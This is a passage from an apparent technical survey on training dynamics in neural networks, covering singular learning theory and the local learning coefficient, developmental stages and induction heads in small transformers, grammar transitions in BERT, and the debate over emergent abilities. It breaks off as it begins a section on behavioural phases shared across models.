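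Random batches make gradient descent resemble Bayesian sampling. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the usual argument that, if the steps and batches are small and the noise varies little with the weights, a run will eventually visit each setting of the weights about as often as a softened version of the posterior predicts. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch softens the posterior more, and without noise the run just descends. Reaching these frequencies can take a very long time, however. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that noiseless training can get stuck in a poor minimum, while Bayesian sampling cannot stay stuck. The paper's theory agreed with its training runs only after the stuck runs were filtered out.

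*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies what noise does to a network after it reaches the lowest loss. One example is the loss a⁴b², which is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The valley around a = 0 is quartic, with an LLC of ¼, and the valley around b = 0 is quadratic, with an LLC of ½. Larsson's calculation indicates that, in the limit of a small learning rate, weights that start on b = 0 wander until they reach a = 0 and then never leave it. Noise would therefore push training towards solutions with a lower LLC when the loss is equal. Larsson has not yet proved that the noisy process converges to this limit, and the calculation assumes noise that is equally strong in all directions, which is generally not true of the noise from random batches. It also excludes ReLU networks, whose loss is not smooth enough.

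Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that if gradient descent settles into a steady state near a solution late in training, that state is effectively a softened posterior, adjusted for which parameter settings the run can reach. This limit on what the run can reach may explain why the superposition network did not get from the pentagon to the hexagon. These results concern long runs near a solution, and they don't predict when training will jump to another. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the link between singular learning theory and the stages of ordinary training as a conjecture.

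### Criticisms and replies

Watanabe's theory also predicts how well a Bayesian learner does on new data. The expected error exceeds the lowest the model can reach by about λ/n, so a low LLC means good generalisation. Some researchers took this to explain why neural networks generalise so well. Joar Skalse disputed that explanation in a 2023 post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, mainly arguing that a low LLC need not mean a simple function. For example, one can build a polynomial-fitting model whose weights are redundant around a complicated curve but not around a simple one. The theory would apply to this model, but the model would generalise badly from little data. Skalse adds that the theorems concern unlimited data, where good generalisation is unsurprising.

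Daniel Murfet, a co-author of both the superposition paper and the main paper on the LLC, was not sure which curve had the lower LLC in Skalse's example, but agreed that such models exist. Murfet replied that the LLC measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a given model, which differs from how simple the function is. In Murfet's view, the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all, but does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism, and both expected the theory to be more useful for understanding sudden changes in training. In another reply, Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam suggested that much of the disagreement came from the gap between the questions the theory answers and those most people in deep learning want answered.

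A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, questions whether the free energy formula describes real networks even if they learn in a Bayesian way. The formula becomes exact as n grows with the number of weights fixed, but the post argues that in the worst case the data needed for it to be accurate could grow exponentially with the number of weights. The formula also depends on exact flatness. Suppose a valley has the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w². Its true LLC is ½, because the quadratic term dominates very close to the bottom. At any tolerance above about 10⁻⁸, however, the quartic term dominates and the valley behaves as if its LLC were ¼, so a learner would need around 100 million examples before the true value mattered. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) makes a similar point about gradient descent, whose noise hides small differences in loss and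 makes many regions look flat when they are not.

The later post also gives two cases in which the formula fails. In one, a network learns modular addition, and its free energy depends on how the weights are distributed across many neurons, not on any single flat point. In the other, a two-layer linear network learns a matrix whose singular values decrease gradually from largest to smallest, as those of trained weight matrices often do. The formula needs a clear gap between the singular values that are effectively zero and the rest, which this matrix lacks. This resembles the case where Martin and colleagues found that separate jumps merge into a continuous front.

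Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the formula's accuracy at a given sample size may be hard to settle by theory alone, so they tested it by sampling. Their result at 600 examples counters the claim that the formula never applies at practical sizes, but a network of 18 weights with exactly known solutions is the most favorable case for it. The critical post does not reject the measurements, but argues that the estimated LLC is informative about how a network responds to noise whether or not the formula holds.

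## Training stages found in small transformers

Researchers can measure the local learning coefficient (LLC) along a training run and check whether its rises and falls match changes in what the network computes, even though singular learning theory doesn't predict when gradient descent will jump to a new solution. Hoogland and colleagues did this for two small transformers.

One of the transformers was a language model with about 3.4 million weights. It had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of mixed text, using each text once.

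The other transformer, with about 52,000 weights, solved small regression problems. Each input sequence had its own hidden rule of four numbers and listed up to eight examples, each with four inputs and an answer. The answer was the sum of each input times its matching number in the rule, plus noise. Because the rule changed with every sequence, the network couldn't store it in its weights and had to infer it from the earlier examples to predict each answer. This is in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of the input to predict later ones with no change to the weights.

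### Setting the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and marked a stage boundary wherever the curve was flat. They based this method on the Bayesian posterior, which stays concentrated around one solution for a while before shifting to the next. They expected the changes in larger networks to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them.

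At a peak or trough of the curve, the slope passes through zero and the boundary is clear. Where the curve rises, levels off and rises again, the slope may never reach zero, so researchers must choose how small a slope counts as a boundary. The slope is measured per unit of log time, which equals the slope per step multiplied by the step number. The same rise per step therefore gives a slope ten times as large at step 20,000 as at step 2,000. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and the amount of smoothing. Once these choices are made, the procedure finds the stages automatically, without using any information about what the network is learning.

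Estimating the LLC across the language model's training took about 200 hours on one GPU, while the training itself took about six. For repeat runs, the researchers used fewer samples, which reduced the compute needed to roughly that of training.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the stage boundaries with separate measurements of what each network could do and where its heads attended, because a flat point in a curve does not necessarily mark a meaningful change in the network.

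### From word pairs to the induction circuit

Up to step 900, the language model learned which token tends to follow which. Hoogland and colleagues compared its predictions with counts of token pairs in the training text. The match was closest around step 900, when the model's loss on this test was only 0.3 above the minimum. At that point, it typically gave the next token about 74% of the probability that a perfect table of pairs would give. The vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens, so words were often split into pieces such as "ab" and "out". Hoogland and colleagues think the small vocabulary may have made the pause at the end of the stage more prominent, because it makes pairs more frequent.

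From step 900 to step 6,500, the network learned common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux". This requires information about token order, which a transformer gets from its positional embedding, a set of weights that mark each position in the text. Before step 900, setting these weights to zero barely changed the loss at any position tested. After that, it raised the loss by a growing amount. By step 6,400, the embeddings of the 1,024 positions lay almost along a single line, which would make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

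The next two stages built an induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Dursley", which the network reads as "D", "urs" and "ley", and later "D" appears again. The circuit predicts "urs". It needs heads in two successive layers:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so the first "urs" carries a record of "D".
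2. An induction head in the second layer, working at the later "D", looks for a token that carries that record, finds "urs" and copies it.

Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token, and this continued into the next stage. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, two second-layer heads began to look back to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token. The researchers tested this on random sequences so that ordinary word patterns could not help. Over the same steps, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th became more negative, which means the network was making better use of context. The LLC curve had one more stage, from step 17,000 to the end of training, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

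Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit begins to form before the network's outputs or attention patterns measurably change. For the circuit to work, the second-layer head must read its input from the same directions in which the first-layer head writes its output. The overlap between the heads that later became previous-token heads and those that became induction heads started to increase between steps 900 and 6,500. Some first-layer heads did attend slightly more to the previous token during that stage, so the evidence is clearest for the induction heads, whose attention changed only after step 8,500.

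This is a real precursor, but the researchers identified it in hindsight. Two layers of eight heads make 64 cross-layer pairs, and someone watching the run live would not have known to measure overlap or which pairs mattered.

A one-layer network served as a comparison, since an induction circuit needs two layers. At step 900, the same checkpoint as in the two-layer network, it came closest to the pair statistics, began to use its positional embedding and started to improve on common sequences. Its LLC curve had an extra boundary before that point. The LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, and the researchers did not closely investigate why.

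The first four stages appeared in all five runs of the two-layer network, each with different starting weights and batches. In three of the runs the last stage split in two, although the LLC estimates were noisy by then.

The language model's loss curve had no series of plateaus, and its gradient never came close to zero, so these stages are not pauses near saddle points like those in the linear theory. One hypothesis is that the network is near a flat point of the loss on some of the data while it is still improving on the rest, but no theory yet explains why the LLC should detect this while the network's parameters are still changing.

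### The regression transformer

In its first 1,000 steps, the regression transformer learned to predict zero regardless of the examples. This is the best prediction that doesn't use the examples, because the hidden rules average out to zero. Shortly after step 1,000, the network's squared predictions averaged only 0.1, compared with about 4.1 for the squared correct answers. Networks trained on a fixed set of rules first moved towards the average rule of that set, which suggests that this early stage consists of learning the average rule.

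The transformer developed in-context learning between steps 1,000 and 40,000. As its predictions for the early examples in a sequence started to improve, its predictions for the later ones temporarily got worse. Its gain from the later examples stabilized around step 23,000, while its gain from the first few kept growing for the rest of training.

Near the end of this stage, the network began to simplify. Each token entered it through a table with five components, four for the inputs and one for the answers. One component shrank until it explained only 2.9% of the variation in the signal, compared with about 24% for each of the others. Several attention heads also stopped responding to content and always attended to the same relative position, such as the previous token.

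Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the network kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on some unusual ones. Hoogland and colleagues tested it on inputs larger than those in training and found that performance deteriorated when the inputs were more than about 1.8 times their usual size. Most of this decline happened between steps 75,000 and 130,000. The network continued to improve on sequences with unusually large numbers in the hidden rule.

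The researchers used the LLC curve to split this long period at step 126,000. In the first part, many weights in the network's final normalisation layer went to zero. This layer rescales the signal, then multiplies each of its 64 channels by a trained weight, so the network's output came to depend on only a handful of channels. In the second part, the collapse spread to earlier normalisation layers, most clearly the one before the first attention layer. Nothing in the training procedure explicitly pushed weights towards zero. From step 320,000 to the end at step 500,000, the researchers again found no significant change.

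All five repeat runs of this network showed the same five stages with very little variation. The stage boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 were also clearly visible in the loss, unlike those of the language model.

Curvature, the more familiar measure of flatness, showed only one of the four boundaries. It started falling around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and started rising around step 120,000, while the LLC was still falling. The steepest directions dominate measures of curvature, so these measures can miss changes in the many nearly flat directions that determine the LLC.

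### Stages in which the LLC falls

The LLC fell while the language model formed its previous-token heads, and it fell markedly during both parts of the regression network's collapse. A lower LLC means a simpler solution, so the networks became simpler in these stages while they were still learning.

The theories in the earlier sections mostly describe growing complexity. A linear network trained from small weights adds modes, and the standard examples of jumps in the Bayesian posterior go from a simple solution to a more complex one. The diagonal networks of Pesme and Flammarion are a partial exception, since their coefficients can switch off again, but the loss drops with each switch.

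In the regression network, the collapse itself may explain the fall in the LLC. If a channel's normalisation weight is exactly zero, the later weights applied to that channel no longer affect the output, and each of them can lower the LLC by up to ½. For example, a 64-output table that loses one of its input components has 64 idle weights, which would lower the LLC by up to 32. However, this argument requires normalisation weights of exactly zero, and those in the trained network are only close to zero. The same problem arose with the valley w⁴ + 0.0001w² in the previous section.

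Training might favour these changes because, at equal loss, the free energy formula assigns more of the posterior to the solution with the lower LLC. But Hoogland and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have concentrated on the more complex of two equally good solutions in the first place, so a late simplification may come from a difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Larsson's calculation, in which noise moves the weights towards a lower LLC, describes one possible mechanism, but nobody has shown that it operates in these networks. Hoogland and colleagues leave a full account of the falling stages as an open problem.

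The language model's falling stage is harder to explain because new structure was forming in the network during it. Hoogland and colleagues could only suggest that the fall might involve interaction between heads.

### Measuring one head at a time

A single LLC for the whole network doesn't show where a change happens. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measurement in two ways. They measured one attention head by varying only its weights and holding all the others fixed. They measured how much a head matters for one kind of text by computing the loss on that text alone.

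They applied both versions to the same type of two-layer language model. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. Automatically clustering the curves, without using any information about what the heads did, sorted the heads into the same groups as a separate analysis of their function: heads that attend to the previous token, heads that attend to the current token, induction heads, and heads that store frequent combinations of tokens. Heads with a low final LLC tended to carry out simple procedures such as induction or matching brackets. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC had generally memorised more combinations.

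Wang and colleagues also predicted that induction would matter more in code than in ordinary text, because code repeats variable names and syntax, and that memorised phrases from ordinary text would matter less. The LLCs measured on a set of computer code matched both predictions. The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on the full training data, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code, which suggested that it had partly specialised in code. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues disabled that head, the model's predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

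The method also showed that the two induction heads developed at different times, although the whole-network LLC had placed both in a single stage. A stage can therefore contain several smaller changes.

Their third result concerns the stage that Hoogland and colleagues could not explain. Around step 6,500, the two-layer network begins to behave differently from a one-layer network. Wang and colleagues suspected that its heads were starting to cooperate on longer combinations of tokens and losing what they had learned about short ones. To test this, they measured the LLCs on data generated by a trained one-layer network, so the data contained only patterns simple enough for one layer. Early in training, the LLCs on these data and on the full data were similar. From around step 6,500, the LLCs on the simple data fell relative to those on the full data across all the heads. For the first-layer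 heads that store token combinations, the LLCs on the simple data began to fall outright. The network was therefore losing some earlier structure while it built its previous-token heads, which may partly explain why the total LLC fell.

These measurements have the same weaknesses as the original LLC estimates, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the estimates, such as which of two heads is more complex, more than the values themselves.

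### Do stages need singular learning theory?

In *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, a conversation between two fictional characters posted on the forum LessWrong, Järviniemi (2024) presents the language model's stages as evidence that the theory applies to real networks. One commenter objected that the phases are only roughly discrete and have a simpler explanation. In the commenter's view, an S-shaped learning curve appears whenever a skill needs several parts that are useless or nearly useless alone.

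An attention head, for example, needs suitable weights both for selecting which tokens to attend to and for determining what to copy from them. If either set of weights is far off, improving the other hardly helps. The two-weight network is the smallest example of this dependence.

The same idea explains why one skill develops only after another. Suppose an induction circuit contributes p × m × o to the output, where p is the strength of the previous-token head, m is how well the induction head finds a match, and o is how well it copies. If m and o start equal and small, each grows at a rate of p times its own size. Growing from 0.01 to 1 then takes about 4.6/p units of time, if we ignore the slowdown as the error shrinks. That is 4.6 units when p is 1 and 46 units when p is 0.1. When p is zero, m and o don't grow. The mode equation for linear networks leaves out this kind of dependence.

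In the commenter's account of the language model, the network at first learns only pairs, because it can't learn longer sequences until it uses its positional embedding. Positional information then lets it learn common sequences and a head that attends to the previous token. Once that head exists, induction can develop. This explanation doesn't require a free energy or a posterior. The commenter added that the LLC boundaries coincide with changes that almost any test for large changes in the network would have detected.

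This explains the order of the stages at least as well as singular learning theory does, and more directly. It also fits the early overlap between heads, because parts that depend on one another should begin to adjust together while both are still weak. It supports the saddle-to-saddle theory of sudden learning, in which the product of several small weights causes the delay.

### How long the transitions last

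Another participant in the discussion thought that, on the singular learning view, most transitions should take relatively few training steps. The commenter, who counted anything with an S-shaped loss curve as a transition, replied that all known transitions seem to take up a fairly large share of training on a logarithmic scale. Their rough guess was more than 5%.

The stages that Hoogland and colleagues report allow a rough check. The last column of the table measures each stage on a logarithmic axis from step 1 to the end of training.

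| Network | Steps | Main change | Share of steps | Share of log time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1–900 | token pairs | 1.8% | 63% |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | position, common sequences | 11% | 18% |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads | 4% | 2.5% |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads | 17% | 6.4% |
| Language model | 17,000–50,000 | none found | 66% | 10% |
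| Regression | 1–1,000 | predicting zero | 0.2% | 53% |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | in-context learning | 7.8% | 28% |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | fragility, final layer collapses | 17% | 8.7% |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | collapse spreads | 39% | 7.1% |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | none found | 36% | 3.4% |

Among the stages with an identified change, only the formation of the previous-token heads takes less than 5%. It is the first of the two stages that build the induction circuit, which together take 8.9%. The regression network's last stage is short on this scale only because training stopped.

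The check favors the commenter, because a stage runs from one flat point to the next and the change inside it may be faster. The percentage also depends on how long training continues. The induction stage took up 6.4% of log time, but it would have taken up 5.3% if the language model had trained ten times longer and 4.5% if it had trained a hundred times longer. The commenter excluded extreme cases of this kind, such as a tiny model trained on an absurd amount of text.

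The rule also would not hold for every network that starts close enough to a saddle. In the two-weight example that began at one millionth, the rise from step 12,700 to step 14,900 would take up only 1.6% of a 20,000-step run on a log time scale. That network started far closer to zero than practical ones do.

A transition that takes 5% of log time still lasts many training steps. In a run of a million steps, the step count doubles during it, so a change that starts at step 100,000 ends at around step 200,000. The language model's induction stage lasted 8,500 steps and included 850 checkpoints, one every ten steps. If the rule holds, transitions like these would look sharp on a logarithmic plot but still be easy to observe partway through.

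### The reply from singular learning theory

The stages in which the LLC falls are the best answer to the multi-component explanation, which predicts when a skill will appear but gives no reason for a network to simplify itself afterward. A researcher from the group behind the LLC studies replied in the same discussion that the free energy formula had led the group to predict, in mid-2023, stages in which the LLC would fall while the loss stayed roughly constant. This was before the transformer results appeared.

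The researcher also argued that these changes would have been hard to notice without the LLC, because thousands of quantities can be tracked in a network and there would have been little reason to single out the weights of a normalisation layer. Curvature would not have been a reliable substitute, as the comparison in the regression network showed. Hoogland and colleagues similarly argue that measures built for one particular skill require someone to understand the mechanism first. The LLC can flag a change without that understanding, though someone still has to work out what changed.

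A large network might undergo many changes at once, and measuring the local learning coefficient (LLC) of each attention head could help separate them. Wang and colleagues did this in a network with 16 heads and found developments that the whole-network LLC had merged. Hoogland and colleagues expect the whole-network LLC to show only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning.

The commenter accepted that the theory had made some correct, nontrivial predictions, but doubted that it was useful yet, since testing the small transformer directly would have answered the same questions. The commenter said they would have a big reason to reconsider if the theory predicted something about a network's later behaviour that people could not easily predict without it.

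The two accounts are compatible, and the stages alone can't distinguish between them, because Hoogland and colleagues observed training without intervening in it. They describe the link between the LLC and the network's development as preliminary evidence and leave the question of cause to later work. A useful experiment would start the language model with a working previous-token head. If induction heads form late because other parts must form first, they should then appear much earlier, as Gopalani and Hu's transformer learned faster when they strengthened its attention to the correct positions from the start.

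## Abrupt skills in language-model pretraining

In an ordinary transformer, an attention head finds the tokens it should attend to by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests a design in which each head can blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion learned during training. This lets induction heads form without a separate previous-token head. With this change, in-context learning appeared earlier in networks with two or more layers, and it also appeared in one-layer networks, which otherwise hardly develop it. This fits the view that induction comes late because the components it depends on must form first.

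Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers of different sizes during pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text.

### The induction bump

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference between the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens, as Hoogland and colleagues later did. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15, so the model typically gave the later token at most 16% more probability. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while induction heads were forming, the difference grew to roughly 0.4, or about 50% more probability. It stayed there for the rest of training and was about the same in models of very different sizes.

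The change was large enough to show in the total loss, which briefly fell more steeply than just before. Everywhere else, the loss curve only flattened. Individual predictions changed in the way copying would produce. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at finishing the name "Dursley" once it had already appeared. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then and they now predicted it again.

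For large models, the window covers perhaps 1–2% of training, so it looks abrupt on a plot of the whole run, but it lasts about as long as the training before it. The metric could not have created the jump, because it is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens and has no pass/fail threshold. It could hide later changes, however. A model keeps improving at the 50th token, so keeping the difference constant may require new mechanisms at the 500th.

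The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning is strong only for small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled the induction heads in small attention-only networks, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this test on their largest models, which had only 15 checkpoints each. With so few checkpoints, two changes can seem simultaneous when one came first. Both changes could also have a common cause, such as the network gaining the ability to combine its layers.

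### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes a transition in how BERT, a 12-layer transformer, learns grammar. BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link it to "builds". The researchers measured how often the attention maps pointed to the correct grammatical partner. They also gave BERT pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how often it scored the grammatical one higher.

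In three runs with different random seeds, which set random choices such as the starting weights, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Grammatical attention rose sharply at the start of this drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The score on the sentence pairs rose sharply only afterwards. To test whether the attention mattered, the researchers added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. Its last column averages scores on language-understanding tests after fine-tuning.

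| Grammatical attention | Loss | Sentence pairs | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Under a permanent penalty on grammatical attention, neither the attention nor the grammar score jumped, so the attention was necessary for the transition. Yet rewarding it made the model worse overall, and a brief early penalty helped slightly, though this advantage faded with longer training. The researchers suggest that grammatical attention competes with another strategy. Under the penalty, the loss curve had a break at around step 6,000, much earlier than usual. If they lifted the penalty well before that break, the grammatical transition still happened, and sooner. If they lifted it long after, the transition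 never happened. Lifting it during the break produced the worst models. A transition can therefore depend on what the network learned thousands of steps earlier.

The researchers placed each onset where the slope of a curve changed most, using intervals such as 5,000 steps. These intervals are short enough to separate the early part of the drop from the later part, but too long to show how either change unfolded.

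### Can the metric create the jump?

Much of the debate about sudden skills concerns "emergent abilities", which large models have and smaller ones seem to lack. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the sharpness usually comes from the researcher's choice of metric. The same outputs can produce a sudden jump under one metric and a smooth curve under another. Exact-match accuracy, for example, gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. This is the hurdle problem described earlier, and it applies to checkpoints of one model as well as to models of different sizes.

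Some jumps remain when the metric changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, note that by Schaeffer and colleagues' own count, 8% of the most jump-prone tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, remained sharp. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks that still show jumps. It also objects to the original analysis's cutoff, under which four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have counted as showing an emergent ability.

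*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored language-model checkpoints on multiple-choice exam questions by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. All three improved markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The transitions in BERT also persisted under continuous metrics.

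A continuous metric can still exaggerate a jump, however. Suppose that the log-odds of the correct token (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens) rise by 2 at every checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Loss on this token | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

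The probability of the token climbs from 2% to 88% in three checkpoints, although learning has not sped up. The loss on the token is a better measure of learning because it falls steadily until the model is nearly certain.

This effect can't produce a large jump late in training. A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens starts with log-odds of about −11 for the correct one. Going from 10% to 90% between two neighbouring checkpoints takes 4.4 units of log-odds. At that pace, a steady climb from the start would reach 90% within about three checkpoints. If the jump comes at the fiftieth checkpoint, progress must have been much slower before it, so learning really did accelerate.

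### One skill in ten runs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such jumps in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each. They tested each skill with a single prompt that had one correct next token. One prompt gave a string and then repeated all but its last token, which the model had to supply. In the others, the model had to finish a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or choose the right one of two names. They counted a skill as acquired when the correct token became the model's top choice.

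Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but all ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. The point in training at which models learned it varied widely between seeds, and larger models learned earlier on average. In each case that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

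After the first 1,000 steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. The whole induction window that Olsson and colleagues found would span little more than one of these gaps. "Abrupt" here means that the change took less than about 1,000 steps, and the checkpoints don't show what happened in between. Such a change is still faster than expected from the rule of thumb that transitions take up more than 5% of training on a logarithmic scale. A jump that fits into one gap after step 2,000 takes up less than 3.5% of the log time in Pythia's 143,000 steps, and one at step 50,000 takes up less than 0.2%.

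Those figures describe a single prompt, though. Baherwani and colleagues found that the jump came at different times for different prompts testing the same skill, even within one model. Averaged over many prompts, a skill would therefore develop more gradually than it does on any one of them.

To find out what changed at a jump, they compared the checkpoints just before and after it. They replaced one head's attention map in the earlier model with the same head's map from the later one, leaving everything else unchanged. They did this for each head in turn, then picked the 16 heads whose maps raised the probability of the correct token most and transplanted all 16 maps together. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Before the jump, both had spread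 their attention almost evenly.

The transplant changes only where the heads attend, so the earlier model must already have been able to use the right tokens once its heads attended to them, as in Gopalani and Hu's small transformer. This is causal evidence from real language models, which most checkpoint studies lack. However, Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same probability that they then reported, so part of the gain may come from the selection. The earlier checkpoint was also usually only 1,000 steps before the later one, so the experiment doesn't show that a much earlier model could have used the same attention maps.

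Different prompts also shared some of their important heads. In the 410-million-weight model, the sets for two copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model learns the copying procedure at one point in training and, at other points, learns when to apply it.

### Why the timing is random

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues turned to artificial tasks. In one, the network read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each of which depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. This is the same kind of target as the product of three inputs discussed earlier. The loss of a one-layer transformer fell in steps, each from learning a single output bit. The researchers showed that two heads had focused on the correct inputs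 at one of these steps. The order in which the network learned the bits differed between random seeds. When the researchers biased the heads towards the correct positions from the start, the plateaus disappeared.

In another task, each new value depended on a small group of neighbouring values in the previous row. The plateau grew with row length, and with rows of 512 values the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When attention was biased towards the relevant positions, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any row length. Learning which positions to attend to was therefore the slow part, and it took longer with longer rows.

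More heads led to a lower final loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so a network with more heads has more chances of finding the pattern. The theory of quadratic units also predicts that a network with more heads learns the pattern sooner, but the reason in that theory is the heads' random starting sizes. Either mechanism would make the timing random and cause skills to appear earlier in larger models. Nobody has shown which of them, if either, operates in Pythia.

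Random timing could also explain why some runs never learn a skill. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size, differing only in their seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would often see failure up to some size and success beyond it, and might conclude that the skill requires that size.

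They found the same split in a language model. They took Qwen2.5, a pretrained model with 0.5 billion weights, reset its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 different random ways, and continued training it on news text with 10% exam questions mixed in. One group of models scored near zero on the exam questions because they never learned to answer in the required format. The other group scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing among four choices. With 1.5 billion weights and the same data, all the models scored about 25% or more. The loss on the exam questions also split into clusters, so a scoring threshold did not cause the split. The distribution of loss on ordinary text had a single smooth peak.

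Zhao and colleagues looked only at the end of training, so their results don't show when a skill appears or how fast. They also reset two layers rather than pretraining from scratch. But together with the Pythia runs, their results suggest that a skill arrives at a random time, and that a run counts as a failure if it ends first. Larger models tend to acquire the skill earlier, so fewer of their runs end without it.

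### A similar order across models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that different models learn skills in a similar order, although one might expect the order to vary if chance decides when a skill appears. They tested models from several families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and the other 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered at least 80% of the questions exactly right.

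Liu and colleagues then compared the order of learning in 45 pairs of models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Models learned copying first, generally followed by simple changes to letters and words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally multistep arithmetic and harder combinations. The order was similar even between models trained on different data.

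Composite tasks also usually appeared no earlier than their parts (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases the composite task appeared before one of its parts, and in 3 cases before both. Those 3 cases all involved giving the first letter of a word.

This is weaker evidence for a dependency between skills than it may seem, because ties count as support and the scoring alone tends to put composites last. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. It then passes the 80% mark on each step but not on the combination, even if it learned nothing new to combine them. This bias in the scoring makes the 22 exceptions more surprising, and they count against a strict rule that models learn the parts first.

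The consistency between models also depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead measured when a model reached half or 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5 and was below 0.1 for some pairs. They point out that a weak model can reach 80% of a very poor best score early without being able to do the task. The models therefore share the order in which they reach a given accuracy on different tasks, but not the shape of their learning curves.

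Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model, tens of billions of tokens apart, so the entire induction window would fall between the start of training and the next checkpoint. Their data can't show whether a model learned any task abruptly, or in what order it learned tasks that appeared within the same gap between checkpoints. Exact-match accuracy could also make a gradual improvement look like a jump, but their claim concerns only the order in which models learn tasks, which this problem affects less.

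Researchers also estimated how a model's accuracy on a composite task developed during training without testing it on that task. They used its accuracy on other tasks that produced similar internal signals, and their estimates accounted for 68–84% of the variation, depending on the model. The estimates rely on the other tasks' scores from the same checkpoints, so they are not forecasts.

### Phases shared by nearly every model

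A model's predictions as a whole are even more consistent. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined the probabilities that 1,418 saved models gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. They compared these with how common each word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in a large body of text, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it.

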